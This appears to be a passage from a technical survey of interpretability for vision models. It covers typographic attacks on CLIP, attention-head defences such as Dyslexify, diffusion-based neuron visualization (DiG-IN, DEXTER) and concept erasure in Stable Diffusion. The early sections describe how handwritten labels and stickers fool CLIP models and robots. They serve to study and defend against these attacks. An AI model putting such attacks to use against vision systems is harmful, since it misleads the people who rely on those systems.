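Handwritten labels on real objects also mislead CLIP models. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. They asked models to choose between the object and the word, both with the writing visible and with it covered up. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the notes reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's RN50 fell from 97.8% to 36.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

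The same ViT-B/16 design scored from 68% to 92% on the attacked pictures, depending on which dataset it was trained on. So at least the size of the confusion isn't an inevitable result of training a model to match images to captions.

Models that combine an image encoder with a language model did better in some cases. GPT-4o, from 2024, fell by less than 3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, by about 8. The LLaVA models all use the same CLIP encoder, which scored 33.9% by itself. The smaller ones scored between 40% and 58%, and the largest scored 84.9%. Information about the object must therefore remain somewhere in the encoder's output, even when the word dominates CLIP's own answer. The attack still matters in practice, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies it to household robots using physical stickers.

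### Separating reading from seeing

In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) asked whether one could remove CLIP's ability to read without damaging its ability to see. They first showed that the two are connected by using only the image encoder to match photographs with pictures of printed class names. They matched 10.6% correctly on ImageNet and 15.6% on a collection of scenes, where chance is below 0.3%. But some of CLIP's reading doesn't depend on a word's meaning, since it could also match pictures of random letter strings with the same strings as text. It picked the right string out of 20,000 for 62% of the nonsense strings, compared with 76% for real words.

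They then trained a matrix that projects CLIP's 512-dimensional vectors onto a smaller space. For the "forget to spell" version, training moved the vector for a photograph with a word on it closer to the vector for the same photograph without the word, and further from the vector for the word itself. An extra term in the loss kept the directions of the smaller space at right angles to each other, because without it the projection destroyed most of what CLIP had learned.

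On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, the projection matrix raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%. It worked on these real labels even though it was trained only on words that a computer had added to images. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%, and when a computer added words to ImageNet photographs, it raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 40.6%. Recognizing text and recognizing objects seem to be only partly separable in CLIP's output.

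A matching "learn to spell" projection needed only 64 dimensions. When Materzyńska and colleagues used it to guide an image generator, the pictures were full of rough but legible letters. The "forget to spell" projection produced pictures of the same subjects with hardly any readable words.

### The attention heads that pass on text

The projection acts on the finished vector, so it doesn't show where in the network the text begins to dominate. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) looked for this point by training simple classifiers on the class token after every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word was nearly absent in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, with the classifiers reaching over 99% accuracy by the end. Attention blocks added information about the word, while MLP blocks tended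 to reduce it.

Hufe and colleagues therefore examined attention heads. They put text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the image patches went to the patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, gave the text an unusually large share. The head with the largest share in ViT-B also responded to watermarks in photographs that were supposed to contain no text.

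To test whether these heads cause the mistakes, the team changed how much of each head's attention goes from the class token to itself. That attention adds up to 1, so a larger share leaves less for the image. Increasing the share made the attacks less effective, and decreasing it made them more effective.

Their defence, Dyslexify, goes through the heads in order of their text scores and switches off each one whose removal helps against attacks, as long as accuracy on clean images drops by less than one percentage point. It switched off at most about 10% of the heads. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs with added words rose by 17 to 22 points, depending on the model. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text had reduced accuracy by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.

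This fits with the second-order lens. Dyslexify only blocks what the heads write to the class token, so neurons on the patches with the text should keep firing much as before, but without affecting the output. The block may be less effective in systems that use more than the class token. LLaVA, for example, also uses the patch tokens, and Hufe and colleagues warn that text could still influence it through them.

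Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found text-reading heads without labelled images. They trained a relative of the SAE that learns separate features for each head, and collected the images that activate each feature. In most heads, these images show similar things. In text-reading heads, they have little in common except the writing. One group, for example, has images with the words "Tamron" and "Tabor". Liu and colleagues scored each head by the CLIP similarity of the images within each group, and treated the lowest-scoring heads in the last fifth of the layers as text readers. This method's success is a little surprising, since text also affects CLIP similarity. But a second score, based on how much the text patches raise each feature, picked out much the same heads.

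They then redirected all of those heads' attention to the class token. The table compares the results with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, a trained token placed before the class name in CLIP's prompts. The figures are averages over five CLIP models. RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of labelled objects and PAINT has 110.

| Method | Clean photos | RTA-100 | Materzyńska's 180 photos | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
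| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify, as Liu and colleagues tested it | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Dyslexify, as Hufe and colleagues reported it | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by effect of text patches | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Image similarity, only when needed | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

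The new methods are ahead on two of the three attack sets. On PAINT, Dyslexify differs from the two versions that always suppress the heads by one or two photographs. Even the gap between 82.4 and 75.8 on Materzyńska's set is only about 12 photographs per model.

The last row shows a version that modifies a head only when its output is unusually large for that head, which suggests that the image contains text. In the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, this reduced the loss on clean photographs from 2.9 points to 0.4. This version is less independent of labels, because Liu and colleagues chose the threshold for each model by its accuracy on images with misleading text.

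## Using a diffusion model to generate images that drive a neuron

To find an image that activates a neuron, a program can adjust the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. The generator makes every candidate look more or less like a photograph. Most recent work uses Stable Diffusion as the generator.

The main example below is neuron 870 in a ResNet50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. It matters for the class "fiddler crab", but people in an earlier project labelled it spurious, meaning it seemed to respond to the background rather than the crab. It isn't a CLIP neuron because researchers have mostly tried these methods on ImageNet classifiers.

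### Sending the gradient through a generator

A generator $G$ makes an image $x=G(z,c)$ from random noise $z$ and a condition $c$, such as a prompt. The goal is now to maximise $a(G(z,c))$ over $z$ and $c$. If the generator is differentiable, the gradient can pass from the neuron to the pixels and on to the generator's inputs:

$$\nabla_z\,a=\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{T}\nabla_x\,a$$

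The first factor describes how each input affects each pixel. It removes any change that the generator can't make. Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the neuron's gradient is 1 for the first and −0.9 for the second. Optimising the pixels directly would brighten the first and darken the second, which is how a checkerboard pattern starts. But if the generator always gives both pixels the same brightness, the gradient for that brightness is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the program brightens both a little.

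Anh Nguyen and colleagues used a trained generator network in this way in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) and produced more realistic images than any earlier method. The generator worked less well for networks with a different architecture. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), these methods often add a penalty to keep the generator's inputs in the range that gives realistic images.

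### Optimising the inputs of Stable Diffusion

In *DiG-IN* (2024), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein applied the idea to Stable Diffusion. They ran the denoiser with DDIM, a procedure that adds no new noise along the way, so the same inputs always give the same image. Each DDIM step is

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon$$

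Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the denoiser predicts, and $\alpha_t$ rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The fraction estimates the clean image, and the rest of the formula mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before.

The program optimises three things:

- the starting noise, $z_T$
- the text vectors of the prompt, $C_t$, with a separate copy for each denoising step
- the text vectors of an empty prompt, $\varnothing_t$, also with a copy for each step

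The empty prompt matters because Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with the empty one, and exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

For a single neuron, the procedure is:

1. Take the five training photographs that activate the neuron most, and have a vision-language model list the objects in them.
2. Generate eight images of each object from a simple prompt. Start from the prompt with the highest average activation.
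3. Run all the denoising steps, decode the result into pixels and compute the neuron's activation.
4. Send the gradient back through the decoder and every denoising step to the three sets of inputs.
5. Adjust the inputs and return to step 3.

With $D$ for the decoder and $\phi_n$ for the activation of neuron $n$, the objective is

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)}\;\phi_n\big(D(z_0)\big)$$

The intermediate results of all the denoising steps don't fit in a GPU's memory, so the program stores some of them and recomputes the others during the backward pass. The gradient gets through this long chain partly because each DDIM step passes on a scaled copy of $z_t$ along with the denoiser's correction.

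The images' realism must come mainly from the denoiser, which tends to remove patterns that don't belong in a photograph. It doesn't come from having fewer numbers to adjust, because the program adjusts more numbers than it would if it adjusted the pixels directly. A 512 × 512 image contains 786,432 numbers, while the noise and the two sets of text vectors contain almost 3 million with 25 denoising steps, which the team used for a related task. The denoiser doesn't remove every unrealistic pattern, and the team also found it useful to average the gradient over random crops with added noise, as MACO does.

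One of the networks they studied has at least four neurons that fire for water. The generated images show a different kind of water for each. The neurons' average activations on their own images ranged from 12.7 to 18.2, but none averaged more than 2.7 on images made for the others. Such differences would be hard to see in dataset examples, which usually contain several things at once.

Although the images look natural, they are still super-stimuli. For 16 other neurons in the same network, the average activation on generated images was higher than on any training photograph, sometimes about twice as high.

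### Adding and removing sand

To check whether a neuron responds to the background, Augustin and colleagues made what they call neuron counterfactuals. They started from a real photograph, found inputs that make Stable Diffusion reproduce it, and then raised or lowered the neuron's activation while keeping the main object the same. To raise it, they maximised

$$\phi_n(x)-w_1\|S_1\odot(z_0-E(\hat x))\|^2-w_2\|S_2\odot(x-\hat x)\|^2$$

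Here, $\hat x$ is the original photograph, $x=D(z_0)$ is the new image and $E$ is the encoder that compresses images. The masks $S_1$ and $S_2$ are about 1 on the crab and 0 elsewhere, so the penalties apply only to changes in the crab.

Raising the activation of neuron 870 added sand to the pictures, and lowering it removed the sand. The table shows the neuron's activation for two photographs, with the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" in brackets. The last row gives the results for an older method that optimises pixels.

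| Version | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.24 (93%) | 1.31 (86%) |
| Neuron raised with Stable Diffusion | 5.74 (99%) | 3.10 (95%) |
| Neuron lowered with Stable Diffusion | 0.02 (4%) | 0.17 (16%) |
| Neuron raised by changing pixels | 9.76 (0%) | 10.06 (0%) |

Across the six crab photographs shown, lowering the neuron's activation reduced the classifier's average confidence from 92% to 18%. Changing the pixels produced much higher activations, but the images mostly show artificial patterns, and the classifier no longer recognized them as crabs. Someone with only those images could easily miss that the neuron is related to sand.

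Neuron 870 may not account for the whole drop in confidence, because removing the sand also affects other neurons. Setting the neuron to zero while leaving the photograph unchanged would test more directly how much the classifier depends on that neuron. The results for some other neurons are less clear. Lowering a supposedly spurious neuron for gondolas left the classifier at least 87% confident in five out of six pictures, and raising one for bees reduced its confidence in five out of six.

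The team also used heatmaps to measure where in the edited pictures the neurons respond. For neuron 870, 86% of the heatmap was outside the crab, compared with 50% for a neuron that the earlier project had labelled as responding to the crab itself. The share was 77% to 86% for four spurious neurons and 31% to 50% for four others. This supports the labels, but the method exaggerates the background's role because it hardly lets the object change.

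A related experiment started from pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, and increased the activation of a combination of neurons linked to the class "great white shark". This changed the surface of the water in both pictures, and the classifier then labelled them as great white sharks. The boat and the alligator were still visible, and neither picture had gained any features of a shark.

### From text vectors to readable words

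DiG-IN produces a picture, and a person still has to work out what in it activates the neuron. *Diffexplainer* (2024) optimises only the text vectors that go into the generator. This doesn't give a readable prompt either, since the vectors don't have to match actual words.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restricted the search to real words. Their method needs no training photographs, only the network under study and several pretrained models. It works like this:

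1. Take a sentence with one or more blanks, such as "a picture of a ___".
2. Put a learned vector of 768 numbers in front of it, and have BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, score every word in its vocabulary for each blank. This vector is the only thing that training changes.
3. Add random noise to the scores and pick the word with the highest total. A technique called Gumbel-softmax makes this choice differentiable, so the gradient can pass through it.
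4. Look up the word in CLIP's vocabulary. Words that CLIP doesn't have become a row of zeros, which makes a useless prompt, so training steers away from them.
5. Have CLIP's text encoder and Stable Diffusion turn the sentence into an image, and run the network on it.
6. Use the target neuron's activation to update the learned vector. The loss is $-n$ for a hidden neuron with activation $n$, and $-\log n$ for a class with probability $n$.

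At first this hardly worked, because the gradient was too weak by the time it reached the learned vector. The team therefore added a shortcut. For each blank, the program remembers the word with the best average result so far and adjusts the learned vector to make BERT more likely to predict that word. BERT itself doesn't change. With $y_i$ for the remembered word in blank $i$ and $s_{i,y_i}$ for the probability BERT gives it, the full loss for one hidden neuron is

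$$L=-n-\sum_i\log s_{i,y_i}$$

Suppose the program is looking for a word for the sand neuron, and "beach" has given activations of 4, 5 and 6. "Umbrella" gave 1 the first time and now gives 7, perhaps because the umbrella happened to be on a beach. "Umbrella" still averages only 4, so "beach" stays ahead with an average of 5. Averaging helps less with new words, because an unusually high activation from a word's first image can put it in the lead immediately.

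The search can pass through words far from the target concept before it settles. In one run for an ImageNet classifier's "patio" class, it moved from words like "head" and "book" through "tree", "window" and "house" to "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio".

### How well DEXTER works

Carnemolla and colleagues tested hidden neurons in a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples. For each of 30 ImageNet classes, they used the five most active neurons in the second-to-last layer. In 15 of the classes, an earlier project had labelled all five neurons as core, meaning that they respond to the object itself. In the other 15, it had labelled all five as spurious, meaning that they respond to something else. None of the five neurons for "dog sled" seems to respond to the sled.

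A hundred people compared the generated images with heatmaps of where the neurons respond in real photographs. They saw similarities in meaning or context more often with DEXTER's images, and similarities in shape, colour or texture more often with DiffExplainer's. They were also more likely to see some similarity with DEXTER's images than with DiffExplainer's. On CLIP-IQA, an automatic score for image quality, DEXTER got 0.94, DiffExplainer 0.89 and the 2016 generator method 0.74. This score is the probability that CLIP matches an image with "Good photo." rather than "Bad photo.", so it doesn't measure whether the neuron fires.

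The clearest numbers are for output classes. The team made 100 images from each final prompt and counted how many the network put in the target class. These are the averages:

| Prompt | Classes with spurious neurons | Classes with core neurons | All 30 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Caption of DiffExplainer's images | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
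| DEXTER, one word | 34.0 | 53.9 | 43.9 |
| DEXTER, several words | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| DEXTER, several words, without the shortcut | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |

DEXTER's advantage over the class name comes almost entirely from the classes with spurious neurons, where mentioning the background helps. The results vary so much between classes that 15 classes give only a rough estimate of the advantage. The comparison is also a little unfair to DiffExplainer, because turning its vectors into a caption loses any information that words can't express.

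The one-word version, which the team used for hidden neurons, did worse than just naming the class. Unlike a class, a hidden neuron may have no name to find, so DEXTER would probably do worse on hidden neurons than it did on classes.

The team also deliberately started the search with a wrong word, such as "lion" for the tiger class. The average was 76.8 with the wrong words and 75.4 without them, so the starting point doesn't seem to matter much.

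DEXTER's words can be informative on their own. For a classifier that separates land birds from water birds, it found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for the first class and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for the second, all of which describe the background rather than the bird. DEXTER then used the words to find photographs with an unusual background and trained a new classifier to do well on them too. The new classifier's accuracy on the hardest group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 92.4% for the best rival method, which finds such groups using the training data.

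In a final experiment, a language model used captions of DEXTER's images to write reports on whether a face classifier was biased. People rated these reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they already knew which classifiers had biased training data, so they were judging whether each report matched a known answer.

### Newer methods from 2026

Zhou and colleagues argue that methods based on prompts have a built-in bottleneck. A prompt can only reach the kinds of image that some text would produce, whereas the features inside a network are often too fine-grained to describe. Their own method, EnergyDPS, has no prompt to optimise. It runs a diffusion model once and adjusts the image at every denoising step:

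$$x_{i-1}=x'_{i-1}+\zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i}s(\hat x_0)$$

Here $x'_{i-1}$ is the image the denoiser would normally produce next, $\hat x_0$ is its current estimate of the finished image, $s$ is the activation, and $\zeta_i$ and $\beta$ control the size of the adjustment. The adjustment is meant to multiply the probability of each natural image by $e^{\beta s}$. With $\beta=0.5$, the probability of an image that activates the sand neuron at 6 would rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to one that activates it at 2. The result still depends on the original probabilities, so a strange image needs a very high activation to have much chance of appearing.

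Their comparison with MACO on DINOv3 also included DiffExplainer, and they tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. Human raters gave DiffExplainer's images 1.95 out of 4 for clarity, about the same as MACO's and well below EnergyDPS's. DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS scored almost equally on an automatic measure of image quality, at 6.75 and 6.78, so a high score on that measure doesn't guarantee a clear concept. The comparison didn't include DEXTER.

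Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, avoid optimising each image. Their method, Vis-Lens, trains a small autoencoder on CLIP's image vectors and arranges its internal space around two centres, one for images that activate the target and one for images that inhibit it. Each training image is free to lie within a certain spread of its centre:

$$\sigma=\left|\frac{\lambda}{r+\epsilon}\right|$$

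where $r$ is the activation, $\lambda$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\lambda=1$, an image with an activation of 4 has a spread of about 0.25, and one with 0.5 has a spread of about 2. The penalty for distance depends on the square of the spread, so it is about 64 times as strong for the first image. To change a new image, the program moves its code towards one of the centres, converts the code back into a CLIP vector and has Stable Diffusion draw the result.

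Zhao and colleagues tested this mainly on models of human brain areas. Another method, which moves CLIP's vector along a straight line, was slightly better at activating three face and body areas. But Vis-Lens reduced the predicted activity in all seven areas of the main test, while the straight-line method reduced it in only three. Apparently, reversing the direction that excites an area doesn't always give one that inhibits it. The evidence from artificial neurons is much weaker. Vis-Lens activated one unit, which responded to green plants and insects, more than the straight-line method did, but the meaning of the other unit stayed unclear.

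*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies optimisation to features inside a diffusion model, rather than using the model to study another network.

### Comparing the four search spaces

The methods adjust pixels, noise together with text vectors, text vectors alone, or words. Nobody seems to have tested all four on the same neuron, so the table combines results from different networks.

| What the program adjusts | Realism | Activation | What a reader learns |
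|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Low, often artificial patterns | Highest for the sand neuron, about 10 | Which patterns can activate the neuron, though they may be hard to recognise |
| Noise and text vectors (DiG-IN) | High | 3 to 6 for the sand neuron with the crab held fixed, and above the best photographs for other neurons | A scene, and what changes when the activation rises or falls |
| Text vectors (DiffExplainer) | Mixed, with many abstract textures | Similar to MACO after tuning | Colours, shapes and textures, but no usable prompt |
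| Words (DEXTER) | High | Limited by what a word can specify | A word that anyone can read and test |

For neuron 870, a word would probably be enough, since "sand" describes what changed in the pictures. The water neurons show where words fall short. The team behind DiG-IN compared two top training photographs, two images from the best simple prompt and two optimised images for each of several neurons:

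| Neuron and prompt word | Training photographs | Simple prompt | Optimised inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 494, "water" | 7.95 and 7.24 | 0.02 and 2.12 | 17.61 and 16.42 |
| 798, "water" | 5.84 and 5.31 | 0.81 and 0.35 | 10.66 and 12.83 |
| 90, "hill" | 7.57 and 5.89 | 0.23 and 2.51 | 7.90 and 15.13 |

"Water" is correct for the first two neurons, but most pictures of water barely activate them. DEXTER can fill in several words, and a longer prompt might activate the neurons more strongly. Still, a word should count as an explanation only if images made from it activate the neuron.

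DEXTER takes about ten minutes on modern hardware to find a prompt for one class. At that rate, finding prompts for all 2,560 neurons in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4 would take almost 18 days.

### What the generator adds and leaves out

An optimised image can show only what the generator can draw. In one experiment, DiG-IN tried to turn one breed of spaniel into another, the Clumber. Stable Diffusion doesn't associate the word "Clumber" with dogs, so the first edit produced a person, and optimisation raised the confidence in the right breed only to 3%. The method could fail in the same way for a neuron that responds to a subject the generator can't draw, and the neuron might then seem to have no clear meaning. DEXTER also discards images that Stable Diffusion's safety checker flags, so it would be a poor tool for studying the CLIP neuron that fires for hate speech and sexual content.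 As with MACO, a preference for natural images can hide unnatural patterns that the network uses.

The generator also adds things that have no effect on the neuron. A picture for the sand neuron may contain sky, shells and sunlight because beach photographs usually do. The grass around the dog's face was a similar problem, but it came from the dataset rather than the generator's training data. Making many images doesn't solve this, because the generator may add sky every time. Counterfactuals are more useful. If the sand disappears when the activation falls but the sky remains, the sky probably wasn't important.

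A further problem with CLIP neurons is that the generator may itself depend on CLIP. The early versions of Stable Diffusion that these methods use encode prompts with CLIP's text encoder. Suppose a search for prompts that activate CLIP's mental-illness neuron settles on "lonely", and Stable Diffusion draws a woman beside a rainy window. The measured activation is real, but the rain may be there because CLIP's text encoder and the training captions link it to loneliness, whether or not this neuron responds to rain. The picture would then seem to confirm an association that CLIP had helped to put there. Words drawn into the picture make this worse, because a multimodal neuron can fire for them.

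Researchers can partly check what generated images suggest against real photographs. Augustin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to look for images that a CLIP classifier and an ordinary ImageNet classifier label differently. The generated images suggested that CLIP mistakes stone bridges for steel arch bridges, and waffles for waffle irons. The researchers then looked for similar real photographs and found the same mistakes. That search also relied on CLIP's text vectors, but ImageNet's photographs were collected without them, and CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's viaducts as steel arch bridges.

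Another option is to use a generator with a different text encoder, such as FLUX.2 Klein, and see which details remain. Zhao and colleagues made a similar change to the measurement, predicting brain activity with a DINO model instead of CLIP. EnergyDPS avoids the problem because it doesn't need a prompt. When Zhou and colleagues added a CLIP prompt to it, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41 and the subjects of the pictures changed considerably.

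## Concept neurons inside Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion can draw images that activate a neuron in another network, but it also has neurons of its own, and researchers have looked for ones that stand for a concept such as Van Gogh's style. A neuron could pass any of three tests:

1. **Activity:** it fires when the prompt contains the concept and stays quiet otherwise.
2. **Removal:** when it is set to zero, the generator stops drawing the concept but still draws everything else.
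3. **Addition:** when its activation is raised, the concept appears even though the prompt doesn't mention it.

A neuron can pass one test and fail another. One that fires for "Van Gogh" may respond to any surname. If two neurons can each produce sunflowers on their own, both pass the addition test, but removing just one leaves the sunflowers in place. Removing a neuron that every painting depends on will seem to affect Van Gogh's style specifically unless someone also checks Monet's.

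Most studies use CLIP or another classifier to decide whether the concept appears in an image. A low score for a concept such as Van Gogh's style means little unless the model still generates other images well, because a ruined image would also score low.

### Switching weights off to make a subject appear

In *Cones*, Liu and colleagues looked for "concept neurons" for particular subjects, such as one person's cat. Their "neurons" are attention weights, so the activity test doesn't apply to them.

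The method starts with a few photographs of the cat and a prompt like "a V* cat", where V* is a rare token that will stand for this animal. The loss $L$ measures how badly Stable Diffusion 1.4 denoises the photographs with that prompt. A second term measures how badly it denoises pictures of other cats, so that it doesn't forget what cats look like in general. If a weight $\theta$ is multiplied by a number $\alpha$ slightly below 1, the loss becomes approximately

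$$L(\alpha\theta)\approx L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\theta\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

Shrinking the weight therefore lowers the loss if $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive. For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2, the product is 0.1, and shrinking the weight by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.01. For a weight of −0.5 with the same gradient, shrinking the weight by 10% raises the loss by about 0.01.

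This only holds for small changes, but the plan is to set the weights to zero. The program therefore shrinks the weights gradually, adds up the products at each step, and selects the weights whose total is above a threshold. For one subject, it selects about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers.

When Liu and colleagues set these weights to zero, the model drew the cat, which is the opposite of the result that would pass the removal test. The model had presumably never seen this cat, so the weights can't have stored it. It makes more sense to think they were interfering with drawing it. *Cones* is in effect a compact form of fine-tuning that deletes some weights instead of adjusting them. Liu and colleagues also trained the selected weights at full precision and got similar pictures, so most of the information seems to be in the choice of weights.

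To put two subjects in one image, Liu and colleagues combined the two sets of weights and zeroed them all. This worked for a cat and a wooden pot without further training. In one layer, the two sets had only 2.4% of their weights in common. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are well separated, but small sets rarely overlap much. Two random sets that each contain 1.3% of the weights would share about 0.7% of their combined total.

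For more subjects, *Cones* ran the selection again within the joined set, using the sum of the losses. This produced images with up to four subjects, such as a woman, earrings, sunglasses and a lake, while switching off about 7% of the weights. *Cones* compared its results with DreamBooth, which fine-tunes every weight in the diffusion model. In CLIP similarity to the photographs, *Cones* scored slightly lower than DreamBooth with one subject (0.725 against 0.731) but higher with four (0.653 against 0.597).

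### Ranking neurons by an artist's style

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the ordinary sense in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They first narrowed the search to a few layers. They gave most of the cross-attention layers a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gave a few neighbouring layers a prompt without the artist's name. If the style disappeared, those few layers controlled it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the prompt for two of the 16 layers was enough to remove the style.

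The neurons are the outputs of the key and value matrices in these layers, 1,280 in all. Basu and colleagues collected several dozen prompts, put the artist's name in each, and compared every neuron's activations with those for the same prompts without the name. They ranked the neurons by z-score, which in its usual form is

$$z=\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1+s_0^2/N_0}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average activations with and without the name, $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations, and $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of prompts. The ranking favours consistent differences over large ones. For example, with 50 prompts of each kind, a neuron that averages 1.0 with the name and 0.4 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, has a z-score of 6. A neuron that averages 3 with the name and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 5 in both cases, has a z-score of 1.

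It also ignores the sign, so it includes neurons that the artist's name suppresses. Setting one of these neurons to zero may move it further from its usual value instead of closer.

Basu and colleagues then dropped the top 30, 50 or 100 neurons while the model generated images. The images' CLIP scores for texts like "style of Van Gogh" fell, but the size of the fall is reported only in a bar chart without printed values. Dropping more neurons removed more of the style but also made the images worse, which could explain some of the fall in the score. Basu and colleagues think the neurons also carry information about other things.

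Even whole layers don't seem to contain all of a style. Human raters compared images from four models before and after the prompt swap in the selected layers. They saw at least some reduction in 90% of the style ratings, but considered the style removed as far as possible in only 14%.

The activity test is also weaker here than it looks, because these neurons respond to the words "Van Gogh" in the prompt regardless of the image generated so far. Cross-attention computes its keys and values from the prompt alone, so each neuron has one activation per token, which stays the same through every denoising step.

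### Removing concepts with native neurons

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with fewer neurons. Switching off 23 neurons removed Van Gogh's style but also changed images for unrelated prompts, such as one for a realistic man. Switching off all 14 neurons selected for "dog" didn't stop the model from drawing dogs. So the Van Gogh neurons also affect other images, and other neurons also carry information about dogs. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) presents the changes to unrelated images as a basic limit on editing neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic.

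In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2025) looked for what they call skilled neurons in the denoiser's MLP blocks. Their method compares what each weight in a block's second matrix contributes with and without the concept in the prompt, and uses the comparison to choose which weights to set to zero. Each of these weights carries a neuron's activation to one part of the output, so pruning can remove some of a neuron's effects and leave the rest. The deletion is permanent and applies at every denoising step.

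Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, measured the side effects of this and other methods. To remove parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune changed about 990,000 weights in 16 matrices, or 0.09% of the model. For Van Gogh's style, Li and colleagues also generated images in the styles of five other artists and of five unrelated objects. The table shows how often a detector failed to find what the prompt asked for, as a percentage of the images:

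| Method | Van Gogh's style | Other artists | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5 | 39.2 | 0.9 |
| SAeUron | 100.0 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| CeFlune | 100.0 | 22.8 | 3.0 |

ConceptPrune left the objects intact but badly damaged other artists' styles. The weights it removed seem to relate as much to painting in general as to Van Gogh. SAeUron, which uses features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), removed Van Gogh's style completely in this test, but it also removed the objects, so the first column means little without the other two.

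Li and colleagues' own method, CeFlune, selects what they call unit neurons, each of which is a whole matrix. For parachutes it selected six, with 11 million weights in total, and fine-tuned them instead of setting them to zero. Averaged over six concepts, the target was missing from 97% of images, compared with 14% for the original model. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned randomly chosen matrices instead, the target was missing from 67% of images if they matched the number of matrices, and from 74% if they approximately matched the number of weights. Choosing the right matrices helps, but most of the effect comes from the training and would occur with almost any matrices. A study that removes a concept without also testing random units can't show how much of the effect comes from the choice of units.

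Li and colleagues also describe NeurErase, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2026. It selects native neurons in the value matrices of cross-attention and switches them off only during the early denoising steps. Li and colleagues don't say how many neurons it switches off or how this affects other concepts.

Removing several concepts at once is harder, according to *Forget-It-All*, which selects a set of weights for each concept. CeFlune averaged 96% when Li and colleagues removed five concepts separately, but 84% when they removed them together. Nudity and churches were the worst, at 65% and 67%. One likely reason is that the concepts share matrices. Among 40 concepts, some pairs from different categories had a Jaccard similarity as high as 0.71. Joining sets of weights worked better in *Cones*, where the goal was to add subjects.

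### A single learned feature

*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) removed nudity from images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 by changing one unit. That unit is a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on CLIP's text encoder, not a neuron in the original model. The SAE rewrites each token's 768 numbers as a combination of 32 features from a set of 3,072.

To find the feature, a language model wrote 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". He and colleagues discarded every feature that fired at all for the second prompt and scored the rest by

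$$s_i=f_i\times\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the number of tokens for which feature $i$ fires, $z_{ij}$ is its normalised activation on token $j$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. A feature that fires at 0.5 on four tokens out of ten scores 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. One that fires at 2 on a single token has the same average but scores only 0.2.

They then subtracted the top feature from the prompt's vectors:

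$$h'=h-\lambda\,z\,d$$

In this formula, $d$ is the feature's direction, $z$ is its activation for words like "naked" and "nude", and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The change happens before denoising starts, so it affects all the steps.

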